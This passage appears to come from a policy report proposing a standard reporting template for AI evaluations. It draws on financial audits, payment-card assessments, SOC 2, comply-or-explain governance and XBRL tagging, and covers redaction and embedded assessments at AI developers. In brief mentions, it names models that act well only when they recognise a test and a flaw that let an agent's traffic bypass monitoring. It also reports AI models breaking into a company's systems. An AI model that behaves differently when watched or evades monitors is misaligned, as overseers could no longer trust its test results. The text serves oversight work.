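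Comparing laboratory results takes more than a shared report format. Laboratories also rely on published methods, shared units and reference materials with known properties. Where suitable schemes exist, they take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same material and compare their answers. AI evaluators could do something similar by running the same evaluation on one fixed version of a model. A shared template would help them find the cause of any large differences in their scores, but they would have to run the tests to discover those differences.

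### Payment-card security

The Report on Compliance, for companies that handle payment cards, is the most prescriptive of these formats. A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and other card networks maintains security rules called the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard has 12 main requirements, divided into hundreds of smaller ones. The largest merchants generally need a Report on Compliance every year, while many smaller ones can complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

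Assessors fill in the council's template rather than design their own report. For each detailed requirement, they record whether it is in place, not in place, not applicable or not tested, and describe the evidence they examined. For example, one requirement is that passwords have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system can't handle 12. The assessor has to check the settings, and can't just write that the company has a sensible password policy.

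An AI template could borrow the distinction between "not applicable" and "not tested". A company with no wireless network doesn't have to secure one, but an empty field could also mean that the company has a network nobody checked. An evaluator who tested a model's answers only in English could mark other languages "not tested", so that readers wouldn't assume the result covered them.

Readers can compare companies requirement by requirement, but they can't conclude that two compliant companies are equally secure. The rules cover the systems that handle card data or could affect the security of that data, and one company may have far more of these systems than another. A company could also pass even if its payroll system, which has nothing to do with cards, has many vulnerabilities.

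Even this format has become more flexible. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, companies have been able to meet many requirements with a control they designed themselves, if they can show that it achieves the stated objective. The assessor then has to devise suitable tests for it. Companies also have to hire specialists to try to break into their systems, which is called penetration testing. The assessor checks that these tests happened and that the company fixed the weaknesses they exposed, but PCI DSS doesn't prescribe the layout of the testers' own report. A larger template for AI evaluations could treat red-teaming the same way, leaving the format of the red-teaming report open and recording a few fixed facts about it in the template.

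The card networks enforce the rules through contracts with the banks that process merchants' payments. A merchant that doesn't comply may face fines or lose the ability to accept cards. The council qualifies the assessors, reviews samples of their work and can remove them from its list. A detailed form is practical because everyone is protecting the same thing, card data, and merchants badly need the card payments that a handful of networks control.

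### SOC 2 reports

Companies that store or process other companies' data, such as cloud providers, often commission a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports and allows the company much more freedom than PCI DSS does.

The main parts of the report are fixed. Managers describe their system and state that their controls meet the criteria, and an independent accountant gives one of the same four opinions used in a financial audit. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months, and lists each control with the auditor's test and its result.

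The company chooses its own controls to meet criteria set by the AICPA. For the criterion on restricting access to systems and data, one company might give every employee a physical security key, while another might rely on passwords and codes from a phone. Both could get a clean opinion if the auditor judged that their controls met the criterion. The report always covers security, and the company decides whether it also covers availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing.

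A customer comparing two providers can easily see the type of report, the period, the subjects covered and the opinion, but has to read the descriptions and test results to find out which provider has stronger controls. Suppose one auditor found that two of 25 former employees at the first provider still had access to the system, and another auditor found no such cases at the second. If the first provider promises to remove access within a day and the second within a month, the auditors tested different controls, so these results alone don't show which provider's controls are stronger.

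Most demand for SOC 2 reports comes from customers, who often refuse to sign a contract without one. Accountants need a licence to issue the reports, and other accountants periodically review their work. Companies can have this much choice because the criteria are broad and set by outsiders, and because the accountants are supervised. Without the criteria, a company could pick a few easy controls and get a clean opinion on those.

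### Where the analogy breaks down

Each of these reports can contain a short verdict because the auditor or assessor measures the company against something that already exists.

| Report | What the verdict refers to | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Accounting rules | The audit regulator |
| Laboratory test | A method and, for a pass or fail, a specification | The accreditation body |
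| Payment-card assessment | Detailed security requirements | The card industry's council |
| SOC 2 | General criteria and the company's own controls | Licensing authorities and professional bodies |

An auditor can call a company's accounts fair in two sentences because the accounting rules define what that means over thousands of pages. AI evaluators mostly have no equivalent rules. If two of them each gave a model an "unqualified" safety opinion, one might mean that the model refused a list of dangerous requests and the other that its developer had good security. The shared word would make the opinions look comparable when they weren't.

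The analogy works better for evaluations with a narrow claim. A benchmark with a fixed version, scoring method and harness is fairly close to a laboratory test, although its result may be weak evidence of real-world risk. An audit of whether a developer followed its own safety policy resembles a SOC 2 report. The auditor could give a standard opinion but would have to identify the policy clearly, because a clean opinion would be much easier to get under an undemanding policy.

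Propensity evaluations, at the other extreme, lack settled methods, so a fixed verdict would be premature. Evaluators could still use the audit profession's free section to choose the matters that required the most difficult judgment, explain why, and describe what they did about each one. Auditors often left out their findings when they had the choice, which suggests that the template should require a finding too. The audit evidence also suggests checking the text for boilerplate from time to time. ICAEW reported a warning from the accounting researcher Minutti-Meza, in *Extended audit reports*, that the new section could become "another checklist".

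Enforcement is the other large difference. Brundage and colleagues, who also proposed the AI Assurance Levels, want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialties, much as laboratories gain accreditation for particular tests.

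Such a body could start work before there is agreement on what makes a model safe. Its inspectors could compare a published report with contracts, emails and test logs to check whether the evaluator correctly reported who paid for the work, which version of the model it tested, what access it had and which planned tests it didn't finish.

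## Explained omissions and added fields

Even a template with good modules will sometimes require an item that an evaluator can't supply, or have no place for something the evaluator measured. Medical researchers can fill gaps with an extension, but a group of experts has to write it first. An evaluator on a deadline needs a quicker solution, and could either leave an item out and give the reason, or add its own field and link it to the closest standard one. Companies have used both methods for years, the first in British governance reports and the second in machine-readable accounts.

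### Comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out how the boards of listed companies should work. It has broad principles, which every company must apply, and more specific provisions. Under Provision 19, for example, a chair should stay no more than nine years after first joining the board. A company can keep its chair for longer, but the UK Listing Rules require it to disclose that it has not followed the provision and explain why, according to Flockhart's *Corporate reporting: FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. This is known as "comply or explain".

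Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance rose, but companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations. An earlier discussion paper by Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) reports average compliance of 76.7% in 1998 and 91.4% in 2004 with eight provisions, such as having different people as chair and chief executive. Over the whole period, companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the provisions.

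The researchers called an explanation specific if it contained something verifiable about the company's circumstances. In 1998, the engineering company BBA had no senior independent director. It explained that three non-executive directors had joined in the past year, and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. In 1999, Reuters said only that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present", which any company could have written. Of every ten departures, about two had a specific explanation, six had a general one and two had none. These figures may overstate the quality of the explanations, because the researchers didn't judge whether a specific reason made business sense.

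Individual companies rarely improved their explanations, and most repeated the same one every year until they complied. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues think shareholders pressed companies to comply and largely ignored their explanations. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and explained this poorly or not at all, but shareholders apparently didn't object until its profits disappointed them in 2004.

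Those shareholders may have ignored useful information. After adjustments for size and the ratio of book value to market value, shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12 percentage points a year more than shares in the others. Better explanations may not have caused the difference, because the companies with poor explanations may have been badly run, and the researchers didn't control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

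The study also suggests a way to decide which items should be compulsory. For each provision, the researchers divided the number of specific explanations by the number of missing explanations. A high ratio suggests companies had good reasons to depart from the provision. The ratio was low for the provision that at least a third of the board should be non-executive directors. About 98% of companies complied, and the rest were more likely to give no reason than a specific one. The researchers therefore thought little would be lost by making the provision compulsory.

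The maintainers of an AI template could do the same calculation after a year of reports. They would probably find few good reasons to omit the model version, but many to omit human comparison scores.

### Why companies avoid explaining

Companies now disclose far fewer departures. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives the number of companies in its samples that disclosed at least one:

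| Review | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing a departure | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 |

The 2025 sample had 100 companies. Some of the fall in reported departures is probably real. Many companies used to depart from the provision on aligning executives' pensions with those of other staff, but only three did so in the latest review. Other companies may have stopped admitting their departures. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from a provision.

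FRC (2026) acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to view departures with suspicion. This is partly why companies declare full compliance, and write boilerplate about it, even if a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better. The FRC now asks investors to judge the explanation rather than expect strict compliance.

An AI template could create the same problem if readers rank reports by how many fields are filled in, which the completeness signal in Evaluation Cards would let them do. An evaluator that honestly explained why it left a field blank could then rank below one that entered a meaningless number. A completeness score should therefore count a properly explained omission as an answer.

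The FRC has five criteria for a good explanation. A company should give the background, justify its alternative, describe any risks and what it is doing about them, state whether and when it will comply, and write clearly and persuasively. The 2025 review paraphrases a weak example, in which a company replaced an outside review of its board with an anonymous internal questionnaire and considered that sufficient. The company didn't give the date of the last outside review, the reason for skipping this one or any plans for the next. A template could include fields for these details.

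### An omission in an AI report

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model falsifies figures when reporting the true ones would lose its user a contract. The model never does so in 300 runs. The template has a field for whether the evaluator examined the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised it was being tested, but the developer provided only the final answers.

The evaluator could write "Not available. We consider our other methods sufficient." This is no better than the Reuters explanation. A more useful entry would be:

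> This information is not available because the developer refused us access to the model's reasoning, for commercial reasons. We therefore don't know how often the model recognised a test. Our result describes its behaviour in these scenarios and may not hold in real use. We asked the model after each run whether the situation had seemed real, but its answers may be unreliable. The developer has offered us access to the next version's reasoning in May.

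This entry gives the background, the effect on the conclusion, a partial substitute and a date. The effect on the conclusion matters most, and the evaluator can calculate how large it could be. A model that falsified figures in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of falsifying none in 300 independent runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who found none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% in runs like these.

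But the model may have recognised a test in 270 of the runs and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 would then be evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and the upper limit would rise to about 10%. If the model recognised every test, the evaluator would have no such evidence. Access to the model's reasoning would help narrow this range, although models don't always mention their suspicions.

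The evaluator should put this limitation next to the main result, because anyone who reads only "0 of 300" will probably be too reassured. If the evaluator has other reasons to think the model usually recognised the tests, it could withhold an opinion on real-world behaviour, much as Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

### Four reasons for an empty field

"Not available" is a vague phrase. The entry above is clear only because the next sentence mentions the developer's refusal. Software that collects thousands of reports would need a separate code for each reason. The same item, the model's reasoning, could be missing for four different ones:

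| Code | What happened | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The model doesn't produce separate reasoning | Nothing, because no information is missing |
| Not done | The evaluator had access to the reasoning but no time to read it | Pay for more time, or ask someone else to do it |
| Not permitted | The developer refused access | Press the developer for access |
| Withheld | The evaluator read the reasoning but left its findings out of the public report | Ask whether someone can check the findings confidentially |

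A blank field could mean any of these, or that the evaluator forgot. Suppose 40 of the 100 reports in a database leave this field blank. Officials could not tell from the blanks which reason was most common. If developers refused access in most of those cases, officials might consider a rule on access. If most of the evaluators ran out of time, that rule would achieve little, and longer contracts would help more. If most of the models had no separate reasoning, no change would be needed.

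The payment-card form separates "not applicable" from "not tested", but AI evaluators also need to separate work they chose not to do from work someone prevented them from doing. When Anthropic dropped a planned check from METR's audit, the right code for the unfinished part would have been "not permitted". The code for evidence that METR saw but couldn't discuss after Anthropic's redactions would be "withheld". In both cases, the evaluator should name whoever made the decision.

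Some evaluators will be tempted to choose the wrong code. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer may prefer "not done" to "not permitted" because it sounds less like a complaint. An outside inspector with access to the emails would be a better check on the entry than the developer, which also has an interest in the milder code.

"Not applicable" is probably the easiest code to misuse, since it suggests that readers are missing nothing. A template could prevent some misuse by specifying which items apply to each type of evaluation, as TRIPOD-LLM's website does. Evaluators who still used the code would have to give a reason.

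These codes cover departures from the template, not from a registered plan like those in PREP-Eval.

### Custom tags in company accounts

Listed companies in the United States and Europe file accounts in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches a machine-readable tag to each figure. The tags come from a standard list, or taxonomy, so software can find every company's revenue without interpreting the text. If the list has no suitable tag, a company can create a custom one, called an extension.

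Custom tags preserve details that a fixed list would lose, but they make companies harder to compare. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore limits their use. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP – XBRL Custom Tags Trend* (2024) quotes the rule that a company may create a custom tag "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist". A company can't create one just because it dislikes the standard tag's label.

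Custom tags have remained common anyway. Compliance Week reports that they made up an average of 20% of the tags for line items in US annual reports in 2014 and 19% in 2016. According to XBRL US (2025), the figure was 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) found that small companies used them at almost twice the rate of larger ones, and attributed this partly to the software and services available. By 2019, the rate was 17% for smaller companies and 16% for the largest.

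Many of the early custom tags were unnecessary. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) examined a subset of filings from April 2009 to June 2010. For 40% of the custom tags, the standard list already had a tag with the same meaning. Another 21% combined or split standard tags. Only 30% were for new concepts, and many of those were variants of existing ones. Companies were still learning the system, so the share of unnecessary tags may well be lower now.

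Later research suggests that the problem persists. *Socio-technical dynamics of XBRL extensions in Europe* analysed 2,448 European filings from 2020 to 2023 and found that companies relying on outside service providers were more likely to have unnecessary custom tags. In the United States, *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls created more custom tags. Companies reduced their proportion of custom tags after the SEC questioned their filings, which suggests that many of the tags were avoidable.

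Custom tags can also be useful. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that analysts' forecasts had smaller errors for companies that used more custom tags. Tags in the footnotes accounted for this result, while more custom tags in the main financial statements were associated with slightly larger errors. Footnotes contain more company-specific detail, so extra tags may help most there. An AI template might similarly allow new fields freely in the modules but rarely in the core.

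### Anchoring a custom tag to a standard one

The European Union also allows custom tags, but companies have to show how most of those in the main financial statements relate to the standard list. The European Commission's *Marking up and filing rules* (2019) set out the steps:

1. Use the standard tag with the closest accounting meaning. If several seem to fit, choose the narrowest.
2. Create a custom tag only if the closest standard tag would misrepresent the figure.
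3. Link the custom tag to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning. This link is an anchor.
4. If the custom tag combines several standard ones, link it to each of those as well, except any that are insignificant.

XBRL International, the body behind the XBRL format, gives the example of an airline that reports flight equipment on a separate line. The standard list has no tag for this, so the airline creates one and links, or "anchors", it to the standard tag "Property, plant and equipment". An analyst who has never seen the new tag can then tell what kind of asset it covers. Tags for subtotals don't need an anchor.

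A company might instead report "share capital and share premium" as one figure. It would anchor that figure to shareholders' equity, which is wider, and to the two standard tags it combines. An analyst could then compare it with the sum of another company's two separate figures.

The evidence that anchors help is mostly a demonstration by the format's own supporters. In XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024), a task force looked at 3,100 reports from 2021 and found over 900 custom tags anchored to "Equity". It grouped these tags by similar labels and found that several companies had created tags for "hybrid capital", which made the term a candidate for the standard list. This shows that anchors can help the people who maintain the list, but it doesn't measure whether investors make better comparisons.

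Anchors are less helpful when the standard tag is very broad. CoreFiling (2021), a software company, found that the most common anchor in 430 early filings was total cash flow from investing activities, which 38% of the filings used. XBRL International warns that custom tags under such general cash-flow anchors often have little in common.

The FRC's *Structured digital reporting* factsheet warns that companies often anchor custom tags incorrectly, and that analysts may ignore custom tags altogether. XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA* reports better results. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, checked 88 companies' balance sheets for common errors and found that most companies had followed its guidance. Problems such as poor anchoring remained in a minority of cases.

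### An added field in an AI report

Suppose an evaluator tests a customer-service agent on 200 tasks. The template has a field for the success rate on a single attempt, and the agent completes 164 tasks, or 82%. But the transcripts show that in 26 of those tasks it also broke one of the company's rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount. The evaluator wants to report how often the agent completed a task without breaking any rules, and no standard field covers this. It could add one:

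| Part of the entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Name | Clean success rate |
| Definition | Share of tasks completed on a single attempt without breaking a company rule |
| Result | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Direction | Higher is better |
| Nearest standard field | Success rate on a single attempt: 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Relationship | Narrower, because every clean success is also a success |
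| Reason for the new field | The standard rate counts tasks in which the agent broke a rule |

Stating a measure's direction would help readers avoid confusing benchmark scores with attack success rates. The European rules have a rough equivalent, which requires a company to give each custom tag an appropriate balance attribute (debit or credit).

The anchor lets readers draw some conclusions even if they see only the new measure. Suppose another agent completed 60% of the same tasks under the same conditions. The first agent must have done better, because its success rate can't be lower than its clean success rate of 69%. But if the other agent completed 75%, readers would need the first agent's standard rate of 82% to know which did better. The template should therefore require evaluators to fill in the nearest standard field as well whenever they have the data.

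An anchor is less useful here than in accounting, where an analyst can often add two figures to get a third. Suppose a third agent completed 82% of the tasks and broke a rule in 20% of them. Without the results for each task, an analyst could tell only that its clean success rate was between 62%, if it broke rules only in tasks it completed, and 80%, if it broke them in every task it failed.

The American experience suggests that many added fields would be unnecessary. An evaluator might add a "first-try solve rate" without noticing that the template already has the same measure under another name. The reporting software could search the standard definitions and suggest matches before accepting a new field.

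Some measures aren't close to any field in the template. A company auditor might count how many staff safety objections managers answered within a month. Anchoring this to a general field such as "main findings" would be technically correct but nearly useless. The FRC's *Structured digital reporting factsheet 2026* (2026) similarly warns about generic anchors in company accounts. The auditor should instead be able to enter "no close field" and give a full definition. If several auditors added similar measures, the template's maintainers could agree on one definition and put it in the module for company audits.

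## Reporting what cannot be published

Sometimes an evaluator has a full answer for a field but shouldn't publish it, or isn't allowed to. The code "withheld" shows that information is missing, but readers also need to know what kind and whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Why evaluators withhold information

Four kinds of information commonly stay out of public reports:

- Hazardous test content. A test of knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions with correct answers, and the answer key could then serve as instructions.
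- Ways past safeguards. ISED warns that publishing everything from a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".
- Test sets. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the answers.
- Trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples.

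Developers have an interest in defining trade secrets broadly, but they may also have a safety reason for keeping them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that the information missing from METR's report on AI research at Anthropic could accelerate other AI developers (White, 2026).

Some information is dangerous only for a while. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws, in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw in less than 24 hours. Evaluators have little reason to hide a flaw once the developer has fixed it, whereas instructions for making a weapon stay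 dangerous. A template should therefore have evaluators state when they will reconsider each omission.

### What to publish instead

ISED wants evaluators to be as transparent as they safely can. If they can't release a dataset, they should still explain how they created and validated it, and provide some metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For jailbreak tests, they should describe the data and setup in terms general enough that readers can't infer the prompts or techniques. Evaluators can therefore answer most template fields publicly. For example, they can explain who checked the answer key without publishing it.

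To deal with leaks into training data, ISED proposes publishing only part of a test set and comparing models' scores on the two parts. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 1,000 questions, publishes 300 and keeps 700 private. A later model gets 90% of the public questions right but only 78% of the private ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/300 + 0.78 × 0.22/700) ≈ 0.023,

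or about 2.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 12 points. The model has probably trained on the public questions, and 78% is the better estimate of its ability. A template with a score field for each part would let readers notice this without seeing any private questions.

Evaluators disagree about what share of test questions to keep private. ISED thinks only a large share would substantially reduce the problem, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. The model might then improve on the private questions too, in which case the gap between its public and private scores would understate the problem.

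Evaluators who test a model on the developer's servers also have to send the developer their private questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offered "zero-data retention where needed" for tests of GPT-5. Under zero-data retention, the company doesn't keep the questions or answers. Evaluators should report whether they had this protection, since it affects how long a private test will stay useful.

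### Three audiences

ISED calls for "layered disclosure" of results to serve three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results without much risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

Who should see the most detail depends on the kind of information, so the layers can't simply give each audience more than the one before. A developer needs every detail of a jailbreak but shouldn't get a private test set, because it could train a model on it. The developer already knows its own trade secrets and decides what the other audiences can see of them.

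| Information | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions | How the evaluator made and checked them; a harmless example | The questions, after vetting and if needed | The questions, after vetting and if needed |
| A jailbreak | A general description and the result | The full method | The full method |
| A private test set | Topics, number of questions and scores | The questions, if they help to run the test | Scores only |
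| Trade secrets | The conclusion, and a note that evidence is missing | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Already has them |

A template can accommodate findings that cannot be published if evaluators set the disclosure level for each item rather than for the whole report. Every version would have the same fields in the same order, so an official with the fuller version could quickly find what the public one leaves out.

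The middle level is the hardest to guarantee. When the parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions in METR's report, White replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A committee of elected legislators is arguably an oversight body that should see more than the public does, but the developer can refuse unless a law or contract gives the committee access.

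### The proposal for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can investigate much more than an outsider can, but they also see much more that they can't publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure:

1. Nothing, not even that the assessment happened.
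2. A statement of who assessed which company, why and when.
3. A summary of the findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
4. A detailed report that adds the methods, the evidence and the unresolved questions.

A bare statement could create a false sense of security if people took the company's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate. A summary is better, but readers can't judge the evidence behind it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter.

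The proposal would let the developer read each report before publication and correct factual errors within a time limit. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, including which recommendations it accepted and why it declined others. At a later stage, the proposal would also let evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a government body in a largely unredacted report.

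How narrow the redaction right is depends on its categories. Charnock and colleagues say their limits resemble those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which allow redaction of information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost everything in a report on how quickly a company's research is progressing. The statement about whether redactions matter is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it helps readers even when the developer interprets the redaction right broadly.

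The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the work. More companies might agree to assessments on those terms. But readers would learn least about the companies with the worst results, and the paper concludes that developers should not be able to block publication.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

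METR had already tried layered disclosure in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk of losing control of AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, describes a private report for each company and a public one on the whole industry. The companies also answered a long questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their own use of AI and how they monitored it.

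Charnock and colleagues report that the four companies shared non-public information but didn't require METR to get their approval before publishing. METR (2026) says the breadth and depth of the work let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also thinks such company assessments can be repeated periodically. A standard template would help, because readers could check whether a company had started to withhold something it disclosed the year before.

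The report has one important weakness as a precedent. METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission. If a claim seems poorly supported, readers can't tell whether the evidence was weak or METR had to leave it out.

Marking omissions is feasible. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models and compared the full text with the public version. It found that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and that the reasons it gave publicly justified them on balance.

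### Current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and announced that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides whether something falls within them. METR could therefore disagree with a redaction and still have to make it, so the lack of a veto protects its findings less than it first appears to.

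METR's first major publications after this announcement came with broader redaction rights, perhaps because the work had started earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary". Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR added that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. This short summary could be used almost unchanged as a template field.

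OpenAI's older terms gave it much more control. Contract excerpts it published in November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. This amounts to a veto, although OpenAI said the purpose was to check confidentiality and accuracy. The outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential, and so did the testers' own work based on them. One excerpt made the contract's terms confidential too, so testers bound by it might have needed permission to tell readers about the approval rule.

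OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay is reasonable if OpenAI needs time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. A template should have a field for the length of any delay and the reason for it, because a finding published three months late may describe a model no longer in use.

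| Terms | What the developer can redact | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Its confidential information, including results from unreleased models | OpenAI must approve the text in writing |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Information in predefined categories, as interpreted by Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 | Confidential information | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request delays |
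| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Sensitive information, but not findings because they are unfavourable | The evaluator has editorial control |

Two of OpenAI's assessors have also explained the conditions they work under. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the group plans to assess in its six weeks and what it expects to publish. Readers can later compare that plan with the final report and ask about anything missing.

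Critics have objected more to evaluators' access than to the publication terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Safety researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Evidence that Apollo never saw should be coded "not permitted" rather than "withheld", because even an unredacted report would not contain it.

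### Fields for a redacted report

A public statement can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

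Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. An evaluator who has read both versions can correct that impression without publishing the figures, so a template for reviews of company reports should include a question about whether the public version gives the same impression as the full one.

The other useful fields are fairly simple. Applied to METR's later report on AI research at Anthropic, they might look like this:

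| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of information missing | Highly commercially sensitive information |
| Reason | It could accelerate other AI developers |
| Who decided | Anthropic |
| Effect on the conclusions | METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss |
| Access to the full version | METR has seen the evidence; Anthropic declined to give it to a parliamentary committee |
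| Date for release or review | None given, though Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off |

Most of these answers come from White's letter, which Anthropic sent a month after METR's report came out. Readers would benefit from having them alongside the findings from the start. Evaluators should also say whether they agreed with each redaction, since they and the developer can disagree about what is commercially sensitive.

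These fields only help if the developer can't redact them too. Otherwise, the developer might leave the routine entries intact and redact the most important evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a partial solution when they investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work.

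A template could extend this protection to a few core items: the scope, the evaluator's access, the publication terms and whether redactions affect the conclusions. AEF-1 would be a good place for such a rule because it already sets minimum conditions for access and transparency. Evaluators and developers could agree on the wording of the scope and terms before the work starts, when neither knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

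### What readers still can't check

Even with all these fields, readers have to take several things on trust. They can't repeat METR's calculation that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, because the data are internal. They also can't confirm that a redaction was immaterial without seeing the missing text. An evaluator that wants to keep its access might be too quick to agree that the redacted text doesn't matter.

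The evaluator also can't be certain that the developer showed it everything. Charnock and colleagues recommend comparing documents with interviews and direct tests of the systems, which makes problems harder to hide but can't rule them out.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to compare companies. If one developer lets an evaluator publish how many of its agents' actions it monitors and another treats that figure as a trade secret, readers can't tell which company monitors more. The evaluator might know from its private reports but be unable to say without breaking its agreement.

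A second evaluator with the same access could check some of the withheld material and publish a short statement of whether it agreed. Where that isn't possible, the first evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. If the developer later released the full version, readers could confirm that it was the original and judge whether the redactions had mattered.

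## Box-ticking, evaluator shopping and standardising too early

A template affects how evaluators and developers behave, as well as what readers learn. If a completed form wins a contract or satisfies a regulator, they will look for easy ways to complete it. People who worry about this box-ticking have a reason to want a looser template, while those who worry that developers will shop for a lenient evaluator have a reason to want a stricter one. People can also object to almost any template because filling it in takes time away from testing and because the science may be too young to standardise reports.

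### Templates as targets

Box-ticking becomes likely if readers treat a complete report as a sign of a safe model, and if filling in a field takes less effort than doing the work behind it well. Some evaluators, and the developers who pay them, will then concentrate on filling in the fields. Because no set of fields covers the whole risk, the reports could look better while the testing gets worse.

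Suppose a template has a field for hours of red-teaming, and buyers come to expect at least 40. If a team's chance of success is the same in every hour, testers who would take 27 hours on average to get past a safeguard have about a 23% chance of finding nothing in 40 hours (e^(−40/27)). If the developer instead hires novices who would take 400 hours on average, the chance of a clean report rises to about 90%, and the report still meets the 40-hour expectation.

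Brundage and colleagues warn about box-ticking but don't measure it. The best evidence comes from other fields. Financial auditors used stock phrases, and some researchers claimed to have followed a checklist in their animal studies when they hadn't. This evidence doesn't clearly favour a looser template, because the stock phrases spread in the part of the audit report that auditors write freely.

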